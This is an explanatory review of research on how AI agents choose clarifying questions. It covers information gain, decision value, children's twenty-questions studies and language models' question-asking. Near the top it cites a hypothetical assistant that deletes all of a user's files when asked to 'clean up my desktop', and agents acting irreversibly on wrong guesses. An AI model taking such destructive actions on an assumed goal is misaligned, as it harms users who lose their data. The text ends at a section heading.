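# Whether broader prior knowledge makes AI agents ask more informative clarifying questions

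## What makes a clarifying question informative

A clarifying question is a question that an AI agent asks a user, before or during a task, to find out what the user wants or knows. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching the web, editing files, writing and running code, and drawing up plans. People rarely tell the agent everything the task requires. The agent can either guess the missing information or ask for it.

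Researchers disagree about whether an agent that knows more about the world asks better questions. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a way to measure how good a question is. The usual measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that responds by deleting all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which of its actions rest on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate.

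Gaps of this sort occur in ordinary use. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They compared the first and final wordings of 203 queries that the researchers had rephrased after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final wording added information. This was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), but also the exact technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). The sample covers only three people and excludes queries that nobody rephrased, so the figures are better evidence of what people omit than of how often they omit it.

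Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that language models often commit to a single reading of an incomplete query and give a confidently wrong answer. An agent with tools may also act on a wrong guess in a way that nobody can undo, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working on incomplete tasks, estimates that when the goal is unclear, giving agents the information they request would raise their success rate by about 15 percentage points. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks, performance often levels off or falls as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user keeps rising. So an agent needs to ask a few good questions, which requires defining what makes a question good.

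### Entropy and expected information gain

Before asking, an agent has some set of possibilities in view. This set is its hypothesis space; for the desktop request, it contains the things that "clean up" might mean. The probabilities that the agent gives to those possibilities are its prior. Entropy measures, in bits, how much uncertainty the prior contains:

H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of possibility h, and the sum runs over the whole hypothesis space. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of three bits, which matches the three yes/no questions needed to find the right one by halving the set each time. If the agent is certain, the entropy is zero.

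A good question is one whose answer can be expected to bring this number down. The standard measure in research on how children and adults ask questions is expected information gain, which *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* credits to the statistician Dennis Lindley. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, who study questions about hidden ships in the game Battleship, write it like this:

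EIG(x) = H(s) − Σ p(y | x) · H(s | x, y)

Here x is the question, s is the unknown state of affairs, and y is a possible answer, which arrives with probability p(y | x). The formula subtracts the entropy that will remain after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, from the entropy before asking. It uses an average because the asker has to choose the question before hearing the answer.

*How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* (Ruggeri and Feufel, 2015) works through an example with 15 animals, one of which is the target. The entropy before any question is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. Five of the animals fly and ten do not, so a "yes" to "Can this animal fly?" leaves five animals and 2.32 bits, a gain of about 1.6 bits. A "no" leaves ten animals and 3.32 bits, a gain of about 0.6 bits. Since "yes" comes up one time in three, the average remaining entropy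 is ⅓ × 2.32 + ⅔ × 3.32 = 2.99 bits, and the question gains about 0.92 bits on average. (The paper gives 0.93 because it rounds intermediate values.)

If the user answers a yes/no question truthfully and each possibility determines the answer, the information gain equals the entropy of the answer, so it depends only on the probability of a "yes". A modified formula covers answers that may be wrong. The gain is highest, at 1 bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. It shrinks as one answer becomes more likely than the other, and is zero when the asker can predict the answer with certainty. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) gives an example of a zero-gain question from the game Battleship: "Is the blue ship larger than itself?"

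Questions with more than two possible answers can gain more than 1 bit. The open question "What would you like me to do with the files?" would settle the desktop request if the user answered it fully. One drawback of open questions is that they leave the work to the user, who may not know which details the agent lacks. Expected information gain doesn't account for the effort of answering. When Rothe and colleagues searched for the Battleship questions with the highest gain, the formula alone often favored extreme ones, such as asking for the size of the red ship plus ten times the size of the blue ship plus a hundred times the size of the purple one. The answer is a single number that encodes all three sizes, but no human player would want to compute it.

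### How the prior changes the best question

Suppose "clean up my desktop" has four possible meanings: sort the files into folders, move the old ones to an archive, delete the duplicates, or delete everything. The agent could ask "Do you want me to delete anything?", which splits the meanings two and two, or "Shall I sort the files into folders?", which tests only one of them. Which question is more informative depends on how likely the agent thinks each meaning is before it asks.

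| Question | Gain if all four meanings are equally likely | Gain if sorting has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want me to delete anything?" | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |
| "Shall I sort the files into folders?" | 0.81 bits | 0.88 bits |

With equal probabilities, the question about deleting has a 50% chance of getting a "yes", and the direct guess has a 25% chance. With the uneven prior, the answer to the question about deleting is "No, delete nothing" with probability 0.8, so the agent can largely predict it. The guess at sorting gets a "yes" with probability 0.7, which makes its answer harder to predict.

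Psychologists call these two forms constraint-seeking and hypothesis-scanning questions. *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015) traces the terms to Mosher and Hornsby's 1966 study of children playing Twenty Questions. A constraint-seeking question, like the one about deleting, concerns a feature that several possibilities share. A hypothesis-scanning question, like the guess at sorting, tests one possibility and usually gains less information. Among the 15 animals, "Is it the eagle?" would yield 0.35 bits, while "Can this animal fly?" would yield 0.92. Hypothesis-scanning is the limiting case of constraint-seeking, with one possibility on one side and all the rest on the other, and a question's wording can hide which kind it is. "Does it bark?" sounds like a question about a general feature, but if the set contains only one dog, it gives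 the same information as "Is it the dog?"

Counting constraint-seeking questions is therefore a poor way to grade an agent. Ruggeri and Lombrozo designed an experiment around this point. Participants had to find out why a man was late for work, choosing among ten candidate causes. When all ten were equally likely, even the most uneven constraint-seeking question, which separated two causes from the other eight, gained 0.72 bits, while a direct guess gained 0.47. When some causes were much more common than others, an opening guess at the most likely one could gain 0.81 bits and had a one in four chance of being right.

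The same pattern appears in the number of questions the user has to answer. If all four meanings of the desktop request are equally likely, halving the set finds the right one in exactly two questions, while guessing one meaning at a time takes 2.25 on average. Under the uneven prior, guessing in order of likelihood takes 1.5 questions on average, while halving still takes two.

All this assumes that the asker's prior is correct, meaning that it matches how often people who send this request in this setting mean each thing. Suppose the agent gives sorting a probability of 0.7, but the four meanings are equally common among these users. The agent will guess sorting directly, because it expects to gain 0.88 bits from that question and only 0.72 from asking about deleting. The guess actually yields 0.81 bits, while asking about deleting would have yielded 1 bit. The opposite error loses about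 as much information. If the agent assumes equal probabilities when sorting really has a probability of 0.7, it asks about deleting and gains 0.72 bits instead of 0.88.

### Information that changes nothing

Expected information gain treats all distinctions between possibilities as equally worth making. Rothe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their measure assumes the asker wants to identify the true state of the world, and that an asker with another goal would also need a cost function. An agent's goal is usually to carry out a task, and the answer to a question matters to that task only if it changes what the agent does.

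The decision value of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the agent's action. It equals the expected result of choosing the best action for each possible answer, averaged over those answers, minus the expected result of the best action without asking. Suppose an agent about to sort a desktop asks whether the user works mainly in the morning or in the afternoon. If both are equally likely, the answer provides one bit of information about the user, but the question's decision value is zero because the agent will sort the files the same way regardless.

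A clarifying question can sound sensible and still be uninformative. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning task in which an agent must choose a blend of ingredients for candy, but the prices in its records are out of date. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so no plan could have avoided the loss. The true price of maltose, another ingredient, does change the best blend. An agent that asks about glucose syrup but not maltose therefore learns nothing it can use. Tang and colleagues measure this difference as regret, the loss that an agent still risks under its safest plan if a fact stays unknown.

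Two questions about the desktop request can also differ in information gain but have the same decision value. Suppose the agent has the uneven prior, may ask one question before acting, and scores 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. Without asking, it sorts the files and is right with probability 0.7. If it asks the direct guess, that probability rises to 0.8, because when the user says "no" the agent can pick one of the three remaining meanings and be right a third of the time. If it asks about deleting instead, the probability is also 0.8. Both questions therefore have a decision value of 0.1, although the direct guess gains 0.88 bits and the question about deleting gains 0.72. The extra information helps only if the agent may ask again. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the related observation that a question with little value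 of its own can be worth asking because its answer makes a useful follow-up possible.

When some mistakes are much worse than others, information gain is an even less reliable guide to whether a question is worth asking. An agent that is 90% sure the user wants everything deleted would gain only 0.47 bits by checking, but it should still check, because one time in ten it would otherwise destroy files the user wanted to keep. In *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, Meder and Nelson (2012) give the example of a patient who should go to the cardiac care unit even if the risk of a heart attack is well below 50%, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a needless admission. They argue that these consequences should shape the choice of test as well as the later decision, and that many highly informative tests are useless once the consequences are taken into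 account.

People do not reliably look for the information that would earn them the most. In the first of Meder and Nelson's experiments, participants learned to sort items into two categories, with feedback on which category was correct. Later they could look at only one feature before deciding, and they mostly chose the feature that improved accuracy, whether or not it would earn them more money. In another experiment the rewards were unequal from the start, and participants chose the better-paying feature as long as those rewards stayed in place. The rewards during learning shaped what people later looked for. Something similar may well hold for language models, which also learn through training what to ask.

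### World knowledge and user-held information

Much of an agent's prior comes from world knowledge, meaning what the agent knows about things, categories and tasks in general. The agent uses this knowledge to recognize that "clean up" can mean sorting or archiving, to estimate which is more common, and to find features that divide the possibilities, such as whether a job involves deleting. Ruggeri and Lombrozo relied on world knowledge when they designed a second experiment about a child late for school and an alien late for a reunion. They reasoned that people know a good deal about what makes children late, and can guess that traffic is a more likely cause than a flooded house, but have much less idea how likely different causes are for aliens.

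User-held information consists of goals, preferences and facts that the agent can learn only from the user. Tang and colleagues mention a dispatcher who asks for the day's delivery routes and forgets to say that one driver must be back by 10:00. An agent with broad world knowledge will know that drivers have shifts and appointments, and so that return times are worth asking about, but it can learn of the 10:00 deadline only from the dispatcher.

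Real requests often mix the two. Among the omissions that Wen and colleagues found, the user knows the missing scope and preferences, but technical terms are less clear-cut. Someone who writes "pain relievers" and means a specific class of drugs knows what they mean, while the agent may be the one who knows what the class is called. The agent can then use its world knowledge to offer a short list of classes for the user to pick from.

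World knowledge also affects whether the agent asks at all. The earlier agent, which gives sorting a probability of 0.7 when all four meanings are equally common, puts the decision value of a question at 0.1. The true value is 0.25, because a single yes/no question would raise its chance of acting correctly from 25% to 50%. If interrupting the user is as bad as a 0.15 drop in that chance, the agent will act without asking. It will expect to be right 70% of the time but will be right only 25% of the time. Its mistaken belief about what people usually want does more harm here than it did to its choice of question.

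### What "more capable" includes

It is hard to isolate the effect of world knowledge by comparing the questions of weaker and stronger models, because a stronger model usually differs in several ways at once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish retrieving knowledge (recalling relevant facts or concepts with little or no transformation) from reasoning (deriving something by combining or transforming what is available). They note that it is impossible to tell from one accuracy figure which of the two produced a correct answer. Choosing a clarifying question requires both, because the agent has to recall what a request might mean and then work out, at least roughly, how each answer would divide the possibilities.

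Knowledge and skills such as reasoning do not grow together. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts that they could not work out by reasoning, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in which a model stores what it has learned. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Release date made no detectable difference, whereas reasoning and instruction following do improve from one generation to the next at a fixed size. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rated 15 language models on 18 scales. They found that size mostly determined the knowledge scores, while models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, abstraction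 and, to the researchers' surprise, modeling other minds. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of that work, adds that reasoning models are also better at interpreting what a user intends. That ability could easily improve an agent's questions even if the agent knew no more facts.

Training a model to ask questions can also make its questions more informative. The clarification model in *Asking What Matters* matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on incomplete software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Its training rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer. So when a newer, larger model asks better questions than an older one, the improvement might come from knowledge, reasoning or training in asking questions, and comparing the two models isn't enough to determine which.

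There are three competing views of how world knowledge affects an agent's clarifying questions. The first is that it improves them, because an agent that knows more considers more of the relevant possibilities, weighs them more accurately and has more features to divide them by. The second is that asking well is a separate skill, which a knowledgeable agent can lack and which reasoning or training can supply without new knowledge. The third is that knowledge leads agents to assume instead of ask, because the more they know about what people usually want, the more readily they fill the gaps in a request.

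## The view that knowledge makes questions better

Van der Meij (1994), in *Student Questioning*, a review of research on pupils' questions, shows that every question contains presuppositions, which the asker has to supply. For example, anyone who asks "Does the Queen of the Netherlands have red hair?" already believes that the country has a queen and that she is the kind of thing that has hair. Similarly, an agent that asks whether to archive the old files on a desktop presupposes that the desktop has old files.

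Someone who knows a category has an idea of what to ask about a new member of it. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* summarizes earlier work in which four- and five-year-olds asked "What does it eat?" about an unfamiliar animal but "What is it for?" about an unfamiliar artifact. They could ask what the animal eats because they already knew that animals eat. Chouinard (2007), in *Children's questions*, concludes from four studies that drawing on existing concepts is an integral part of asking. People who know too little may not notice that they have something to ask. Graesser and Person list this as one reason students ask so few questions, since students have difficulty identifying gaps in their knowledge unless they already know the subject well.

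If this view is right, people who know more about a subject should ask more informative questions about it, and giving people who know less the missing knowledge should improve their questions.

### The age trend in the 20-questions game

The oldest evidence comes from children, who learn a lot about the world between the ages of four and ten. In Mosher and Hornsby's 1966 experiment, based on the game 20 questions, a child sees a set of pictures and has to find the one the experimenter has in mind, using as few yes/no questions as possible. They also gave children aged 6 to 11 a game without pictures, which Ruggeri and Lombrozo describe. In this game, the child has to find out why a man's car went off the road and hit a tree. The answer is that rain had made a curve slippery. The younger children tended to test one story at a time, for example that an animal had run across the road. Older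 children more often asked something like "Does it have something to do with the weather?" One child explained the plan behind such questions: ask about the road, the weather, the car and the person, then keep narrowing down the group at fault. A child has to know what kinds of things cause accidents to make that plan.

Herwig (1982) found that the share of hypothesis-scanning questions, or direct guesses, fell with age, from about 95% among preschoolers to 90% among first graders and 83% among second graders, according to *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021). In other studies, about 80% of fifth graders' questions were constraint-seeking.

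The percentages depend heavily on the materials. Among children of about ten, 41% of questions were constraint-seeking in Ruggeri and Feufel's game with animals and professions, but only 20% were in Ruggeri and Lombrozo's game about a man who was late for work. Adults asked a much higher percentage of constraint-seeking questions in both studies (72% and 51%). Expected information gain also rose with age in Ruggeri and Feufel's game, from an average of 0.5 bits per question for 7-year-olds to 0.7 for 10-year-olds and 0.9 for adults.

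But age is a poor stand-in for knowledge. Ruggeri and Lombrozo point out that older children also have better language and working memory, and are better at sorting information into levels and switching between ways of thinking. Most studies of the game, including their own, did not measure these abilities separately. According to Nakashima (1978), Mosher and Hornsby attributed the trend to differences in how children mentally represent things, rather than to older children knowing more facts, and assumed that constraint-seeking requires symbolic representation. Better evidence would come from comparing people of the same age who know different amounts about what they are asking about, or from teaching some of them what they don't know.

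### Familiar categories and the features that come to mind

Ruggeri and Feufel made such a comparison with 114 children and 94 adults. Each player saw 20 words on a screen, either all animals or all professions, and had to find the target word. The researchers expected children to do better with animals than with professions, because children learn about animals at school and can often tell them apart by appearance, but learn about professions later.

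Ten-year-olds' questions gained 0.8 bits on average when the words were animals and 0.5 when they were professions. That difference is larger than the average difference between 10-year-olds and adults, and age cannot explain it. For 7-year-olds the difference was smaller (0.6 against 0.5 bits) and could be due to chance. Adults also did somewhat worse with professions (0.8 bits against 0.9), although the researchers had expected them to do equally well with both. So professions may be harder to divide into groups, and lack of knowledge may explain only part of the 10-year-olds' difficulty.

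The experiment also varied how specific the words were. Some players saw everyday terms such as "dog" and "musician" (basic-level terms, in psychology), while others saw "Dalmatian" and "flute player". With basic-level terms, 58% of the questions were constraint-seeking, compared with 43% with the specific ones, and the average gain was 0.8 bits instead of 0.7. In a pilot test, adults could nearly always name the broader category that a specific term belonged to, and children could do so about three-quarters of the time. Most players who saw "Dalmatian" could therefore have asked the same questions as players who saw "dog", so the difference was not due to a lack of knowledge.

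A second study helps explain why they did not. Ruggeri and Feufel asked people to list features that set one item apart from the other 19. For "dog" or "doctor", 40% of the features also applied to some of the other items, as having four legs does. For "Dalmatian" or "dentist", only 5% did, because people thought of black and white spots or of fixing teeth. Asking about spots does not help divide a set of animals in half. An asker therefore has to both know a useful feature and think of it when it is needed.

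Herwig's earlier experiment also suggested that knowledge improves questions. Specific items improved children's questions, but only if the children had first had a chance to group the items into categories. Without that preparation, they did best with basic-level items. Similarly, according to Ruggeri and colleagues' summary, Legare and colleagues (2013) found that preschoolers who were better at identifying different features of the same objects, such as color and pattern, and at regrouping the objects by those features also asked more effective questions. But regrouping objects is partly a skill, so this result fits the view that asking well is a separate skill about as well as it fits this one.

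In Ruggeri and Feufel's third study, players didn't have to think of features themselves. They chose each question from six ready-made ones, two of them constraint-seeking. It no longer mattered whether the words were basic-level or specific, and the difference between animals and professions almost disappeared (0.79 against 0.75 bits). This supports the idea that knowledge helps mainly by giving the asker more and better questions to choose from. The age differences remained, though: adults picked questions worth 0.9 bits, 10-year-olds 0.7 and 7-year-olds 0.6. Some of this may still reflect knowledge, since a player has to know which animals live in water to judge how well "Does it live in the water?" divides the set. But part of the improvement with age probably comes from getting better at choosing.

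### Giving children the features

Ruggeri and colleagues came close to manipulating knowledge directly. They showed 125 children aged 4 to 6 a music machine and 16 monster cards. One kind of monster turned the machine on, and the child had to find out which by asking questions that the experimenter could answer with "yes", "no" or "some".

The monsters were grouped by pattern, then shape, then color. Eight were dotted and eight were solid. Each pattern had two body shapes, with four monsters per shape, and each shape came in two colors, with two monsters per color. The kind that turned on the machine could be any of 14 groups: two patterns, four shapes or eight colors. If all 14 are equally likely, a first question about the dotted monsters gains about 1.30 bits of information, one about the triangular monsters 1.15 and one about the red monsters 0.75. The best strategy is to ask about pattern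 first, then shape, then color, which takes three questions.

All the children first practiced on two small sets of monsters. In the main game, 69 of them heard only that they should find the right kind of monster by asking questions. The other 56 also heard that the answer might be a pattern, a shape or a color, and the experimenter listed every pattern, shape and color in the set. Each child had ten tokens, gave up one for each question and could trade the rest for stickers. The experimenter answered "no" each time until only one pair of monsters of the same color was left, so that no child could win early with a lucky guess.

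| | Without the list of features | With the list | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions that were about one color | 78% | 62% | 85% | 68% | 61% |
| Share of children whose first question was about one color | 63% | 41% | 75% | 51% | 36% |

Children who heard the list asked fewer questions about single colors and needed fewer questions in total. They also gained more information from their questions, but this effect was small. The list accounted for about 3% of the variation between children, and age for about 10%. At the end, 73% of the children who had heard the list could explain that color set the last pair apart, compared with 46% of the others.

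Earlier attempts to teach children a questioning strategy produced weaker or less consistent results. Ruggeri and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Denney, in which children watched adults ask constraint-seeking questions. The 6-year-olds did not change their approach, and the 10-year-olds improved but had lost the benefit a week later. In 1989, Courage explicitly taught 4-, 5- and 7-year-olds how to ask such questions, and only the 5-year-olds clearly improved. A few sentences about features helped where much of this teaching had not, which is probably the best single piece of evidence that knowledge improves questions. However, this comparison is between separate experiments, and Ruggeri and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasted.

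It is also unclear what the list gave the children. They could already see the patterns, shapes and colors on the cards, so the experimenter was mostly drawing their attention to these features and telling them which ones might matter. The experimenter also always named pattern first, then shape, then color, which is the order of the best strategy, so some children may just have followed that order. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that they should have varied it.

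With the list, children mostly moved away from the least informative questions but did not adopt the best strategy. The list helped all three age groups about equally. If younger children asked worse questions mainly because they had trouble finding features, the list should have helped 4-year-olds the most, although groups of about 20 children are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that young children struggle partly with finding features, and perhaps also with seeing how the groups fit inside one another and therefore which question would be more informative.

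### Knowing which answers are likely

World knowledge supplies features, and it also shapes the prior. Ruggeri and Lombrozo propose that people test one possibility directly if it seems sufficiently more likely than the rest, and otherwise ask a question that narrows the set. An asker who follows this rule needs to know the possibilities and roughly how likely each one is.

Their experiment with the man who was late for work supports the rule. When the ten candidate causes were equally common, 41% of the questions were constraint-seeking. When some causes were much more common than others, the share fell to 26%, because people made more direct guesses. Even the 7-year-olds shifted in this direction. But guessing was risky. When the causes were unequally common, participants needed an average of 4.2 questions to find a common cause and 5.9 to find a rare one.

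Children used the frequencies less effectively. Among participants who opened with a guess, 88% of young adults chose one of the two most common causes, but fewer than half of the children did. Many children guessed that the man had to drop off his own children at school, which the cards gave as only moderately common. Ruggeri and Lombrozo suspect that the children were relying on their own experience of being taken to school by their parents every day. If so, their prior knowledge made their questions worse because it did not match the situation they were asking about.

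In Ruggeri and Lombrozo's second experiment, 273 participants had to explain why a man, a boy or an alien was late, without being given a list of causes. The researchers expected more constraint-seeking questions about the alien, but familiarity had no detectable effect on the type of question, the number of questions or how many people found the answer. This doesn't count heavily against the view, because the alien was probably too familiar. In one version, its spaceship was stuck in a traffic jam, which anyone who knows why people are late can guess.

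Beliefs about likelihood mattered more than familiarity. When the cause was a traffic jam, 79% of participants found the full explanation, but only 43% did when the cause was waiting for a plumber, which people considered less likely. Participants also adjusted their questions to the answers they got. After a constraint-seeking question, they asked another one 57% of the time if the answer was "no", but only 23% of the time if it was "yes". Ruggeri and Lombrozo interpret a "no" as a sign to the asker that prior beliefs are a poor guide in this case. The youngest children guessed the most, perhaps partly because they gave higher estimates than adults of how often traffic or a plumber makes someone late (40 times in 100 on average, against 30).

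### Pupils and cooks who know more

Studies of learning offer a more direct comparison of people who know more and less. In *Question asking*, Van der Meij (1990) had fifth graders with little or much prior knowledge indicate the meanings of a set of words. For each word, they could ask a global question, a specific question or none. When pupils had to produce questions instead of selecting them, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. Global questions, like other open questions, can still be informative, but they leave more of the work to the person answering.

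A 1984 experiment by Flammer and colleagues, described in van der Meij's later review, is closer to an agent's situation. People who had to make a chocolate mousse could first ask for all the information they thought they would need. Those who knew more about cooking asked more about how to organize the task and what the result should be like. Van der Meij reports that several other studies also found that people with more knowledge ask more of these higher-order questions. But in nine out of ten studies, people who knew less asked more questions overall, which contradicts Miyake and Norman's well-known suggestion that questions are most frequent at moderate levels of knowledge.

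These studies compare people who already differed in what they knew, and who may also have differed in other ways, such as verbal ability. Van der Meij found that fifth graders with low verbal ability sometimes began a question, couldn't finish it and gave up. The questions they did finish were often vague, such as "Does imitate have something to do with doing something?" A pupil with high verbal ability might ask whether "estimation" has something to do with making a guess. That question is more specific mainly because the pupil already partly knows what the word means. For questions about words, verbal ability and knowledge are almost impossible to separate.

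### Language models on less familiar ground

A single language model knows more about some parts of the world than others. If it plays 20 questions about both, its general reasoning ability and any training in asking questions stay the same across games, whereas in children these change along with knowledge. *The World According to LLMs* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using Geo20Q+, a dataset of 8,375 things (such as foods, landmarks and animals) and 24,049 notable people, each clearly linked to one country.

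Lalai and colleagues had three models play twenty questions: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well behind the best models. One copy of a model was given the target and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while another copy of the same model asked the questions. The targets for each continent were the 100 people and the 100 things with the most views on English Wikipedia. The table shows how often the models found the target within 20 questions, averaged over the three models.

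| | North America | Europe | Asia | South America | Africa | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.0% | 43.8% | 26.5% | 24.8% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Things | 9.0% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 15.5% | 7.5% |

The models found North Americans and Europeans about twice as often as people from elsewhere. A second comparison used the ten most popular people from each of 172 countries. Gemini found 30.9% of those from the richer countries of the Global North and 10.2% of those from the Global South, and the other two models showed similar gaps. If models know more about famous Americans and Europeans, the view predicts this result. Two other results fit less well. Among things, the models did best with African ones, and they scored low on Australians even though Australia is a rich English-speaking country.

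When Lalai and colleagues let the models continue for up to 150 turns, most of the differences shrank. The models found 77.8% of the Africans and 76.8% of the Europeans, and Gemini found more people from the Global South (83.9%) than from the North (71.6%). But successful games took longer for people from outside Europe and North America, averaging 32 to 35 turns instead of 26 to 28. So the models often knew enough to find these people but used that knowledge less efficiently. This resembles the "Dalmatian" result, in which players knew the useful features but did not think of them. Success also depended on the language of the game. With unlimited turns, Gemini found 53% of the Asian things when it played in English but only 15% in Hindi and 11% in Mandarin.

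Lalai and colleagues also tested how closely success correlates with a target's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, and its frequency in text, measured by mentions in Dolma. Dolma is a public collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which they used in place of the models' unpublished training data. For people, a 1% increase in page views was associated with 0.2% to 0.3% higher odds of success within 20 questions, and the results for Dolma mentions were similar. For things, page views made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that popularity and frequency correlate only mildly with success and cannot fully explain the regional differences.

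For people, the relationship is stronger than it looks from those percentages, because they compound. A model's odds of finding a person rise by 0.2% to 0.3% for each 1% increase in page views, so they are 1.6 to 2 times as high for someone with ten times the page views. Page views also accounted for 15% to 29% of the variation in how many questions the models needed to find a person within the 20-question limit, and mentions in Dolma accounted for 7% to 13%. In most other settings the share was below 10%. The sample included only the most viewed people and things from each continent, so it covered a narrow range of fame, which tends to weaken such correlations.

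A bigger problem is that success in the game doesn't directly measure how good the questions were. The model that answers is a copy of the one that asks, so it may also give wrong answers when the target is obscure, and then even excellent questions will fail. Or the asking model may narrow the field well but not come up with the right name. Lalai and colleagues did not calculate the information gain of the questions or analyze the wrong guesses. In principle, the number of questions was not the limit, because an asker who knew all 32,424 entries in Geo20Q+ could find any of them in about 15 questions by halving the set each time.

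The models' prior may also have been wrong for this game. A model trained mostly on text about Americans and Europeans may treat them as the likeliest targets and use its first questions on distinctions that matter only if the target is one of them. That expectation might often be right in ordinary conversation, but Lalai and colleagues gave every continent the same number of targets. The models' lower success with targets from other continents could then come partly from this prior, in addition to gaps in their knowledge of those people.

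## The view that asking well is a separate skill

Adults picked better questions than children did, even when Ruggeri and Feufel gave players ready-made questions to choose from. This fits the view that world knowledge does not supply the ability to choose a question, put it into words or know when to stop asking. Studies of children test this view by looking for children who know enough to ask well but still ask badly. Studies of language models mostly test whether practice in asking improves a model's questions without teaching it more about the world.

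### Stopping when the answer is known

In *Children search for information as efficiently as adults*, Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues showed 70 children and adults 16 pictures of objects in nested categories, such as furniture, chairs and rocking chairs. One category, which could be at any level, had a special property, such as turning on a machine. Participants asked about the objects until they could name that category.

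| | Age 7 | Age 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before giving the solution | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Average gain of all these questions (bits) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Average gain of the questions asked while more than one category was possible (bits) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Questions asked after only one category was left | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Once only one category is left, further questions provide no information. Yet 83% of the 7-year-olds asked at least one such question, as did 70% of the 10-year-olds and 52% of the adults. One child explained, "let me try just one more question, to be sure". Without these questions, the differences in information gain between the age groups were small enough to be due to chance. Knowing more about furniture would not have helped a child who had already ruled out every category but one.

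The age groups may still have differed in how they chose questions. Each group had only about 23 members, and the average gain did rise with age. On average, adults opened with a question about the broadest categories in 1.9 of their three games, and 7-year-olds in 0.4. The journal article on this research, *Sources of developmental change in the efficiency of information search* (2016), reports mixed support for the idea that children have trouble thinking beyond single objects. The extra questions may also have been more useful than they look. Children may have considered answers that the researchers' model left out, such as "a desk or a high chair", although no child proposed one. Checking also makes sense if an answer might be wrong, as a user's answers sometimes are.

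Younger children keep asking even longer after they have enough information. In *Preschoolers' information search strategies*, Chai, Xu and colleagues (2023) had 67 children aged 4 to 6 point at pictures one at a time to find out what kind of thing existed on a distant planet. The experimenter had first sorted the pictures into categories and asked the children to name them, so they had the knowledge they needed. The children took an average of 6.3 queries to narrow the options to one category, which is better than the 7.4 of a simulated player that pointed at random but worse than the 4.4 of an ideal player. The simulated player stopped at that point, but the children made another 4.5 queries, for a total of 10.8.

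Chai and colleagues also report that the children match the ideal player after excluding every query whose answer the children could have worked out. But this comparison is weak evidence about skill, because excluding such queries brings even the random player down to 4.6.

### Putting a question into words

Language may be another obstacle. Swaboda, Meder and Ruggeri (2022), in *Finding the (Most Efficient) Way Out of a Maze*, gave 124 children aged 4 to 7 two games. In one, children asked yes/no questions to find one monster among eight. In the other, they looked for the open path through a maze by lifting cards that covered its passages. Both games had the same structure, with eight possible solutions arranged in three levels, so three well-chosen queries were always enough. The younger children made much better queries in the maze, where they did about as well as the 7-year-olds. The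 7-year-olds did about equally well in both games.

The maze removed the need to speak, but it also laid out the possibilities in space, so either could have helped. Three follow-up experiments addressed this:

- Children could point at cards showing the monsters' shapes, patterns and colors instead of asking aloud. They now did equally well in both games. Of the 4-year-olds, 54% only pointed and never spoke a question, compared with 10% of the 7-year-olds.
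- Children could see the features laid out in front of them but had to ask aloud. Their questions were no better than in the original monster game.
- The experimenter described one monster's shape, pattern and color, and the children named these features for the other seven. This didn't improve their questions either.

Children who had just named every relevant feature still asked poor questions. This is probably the strongest evidence from children that knowing the possibilities is not enough to ask well. Hearing a list of features did help children in a 2021 experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues, but the answer in that game could itself be a pattern, a shape or a color, so the list also gave them the possible answers.

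Swaboda and colleagues conclude that young children struggle mainly with the verbal side of the game. Chai and colleagues disagree, since the children in their study did not have to speak and were still inefficient. Both may be right about their own games. In the monster game, the experimenter removed the monsters each answer ruled out, and the game ended when one was left, so children could not keep asking for too long.

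Language models write fluent questions, so they have no close equivalent of this difficulty with wording. Choosing which question to ask and deciding when to stop asking could still be hard for them.

### Teaching people to ask

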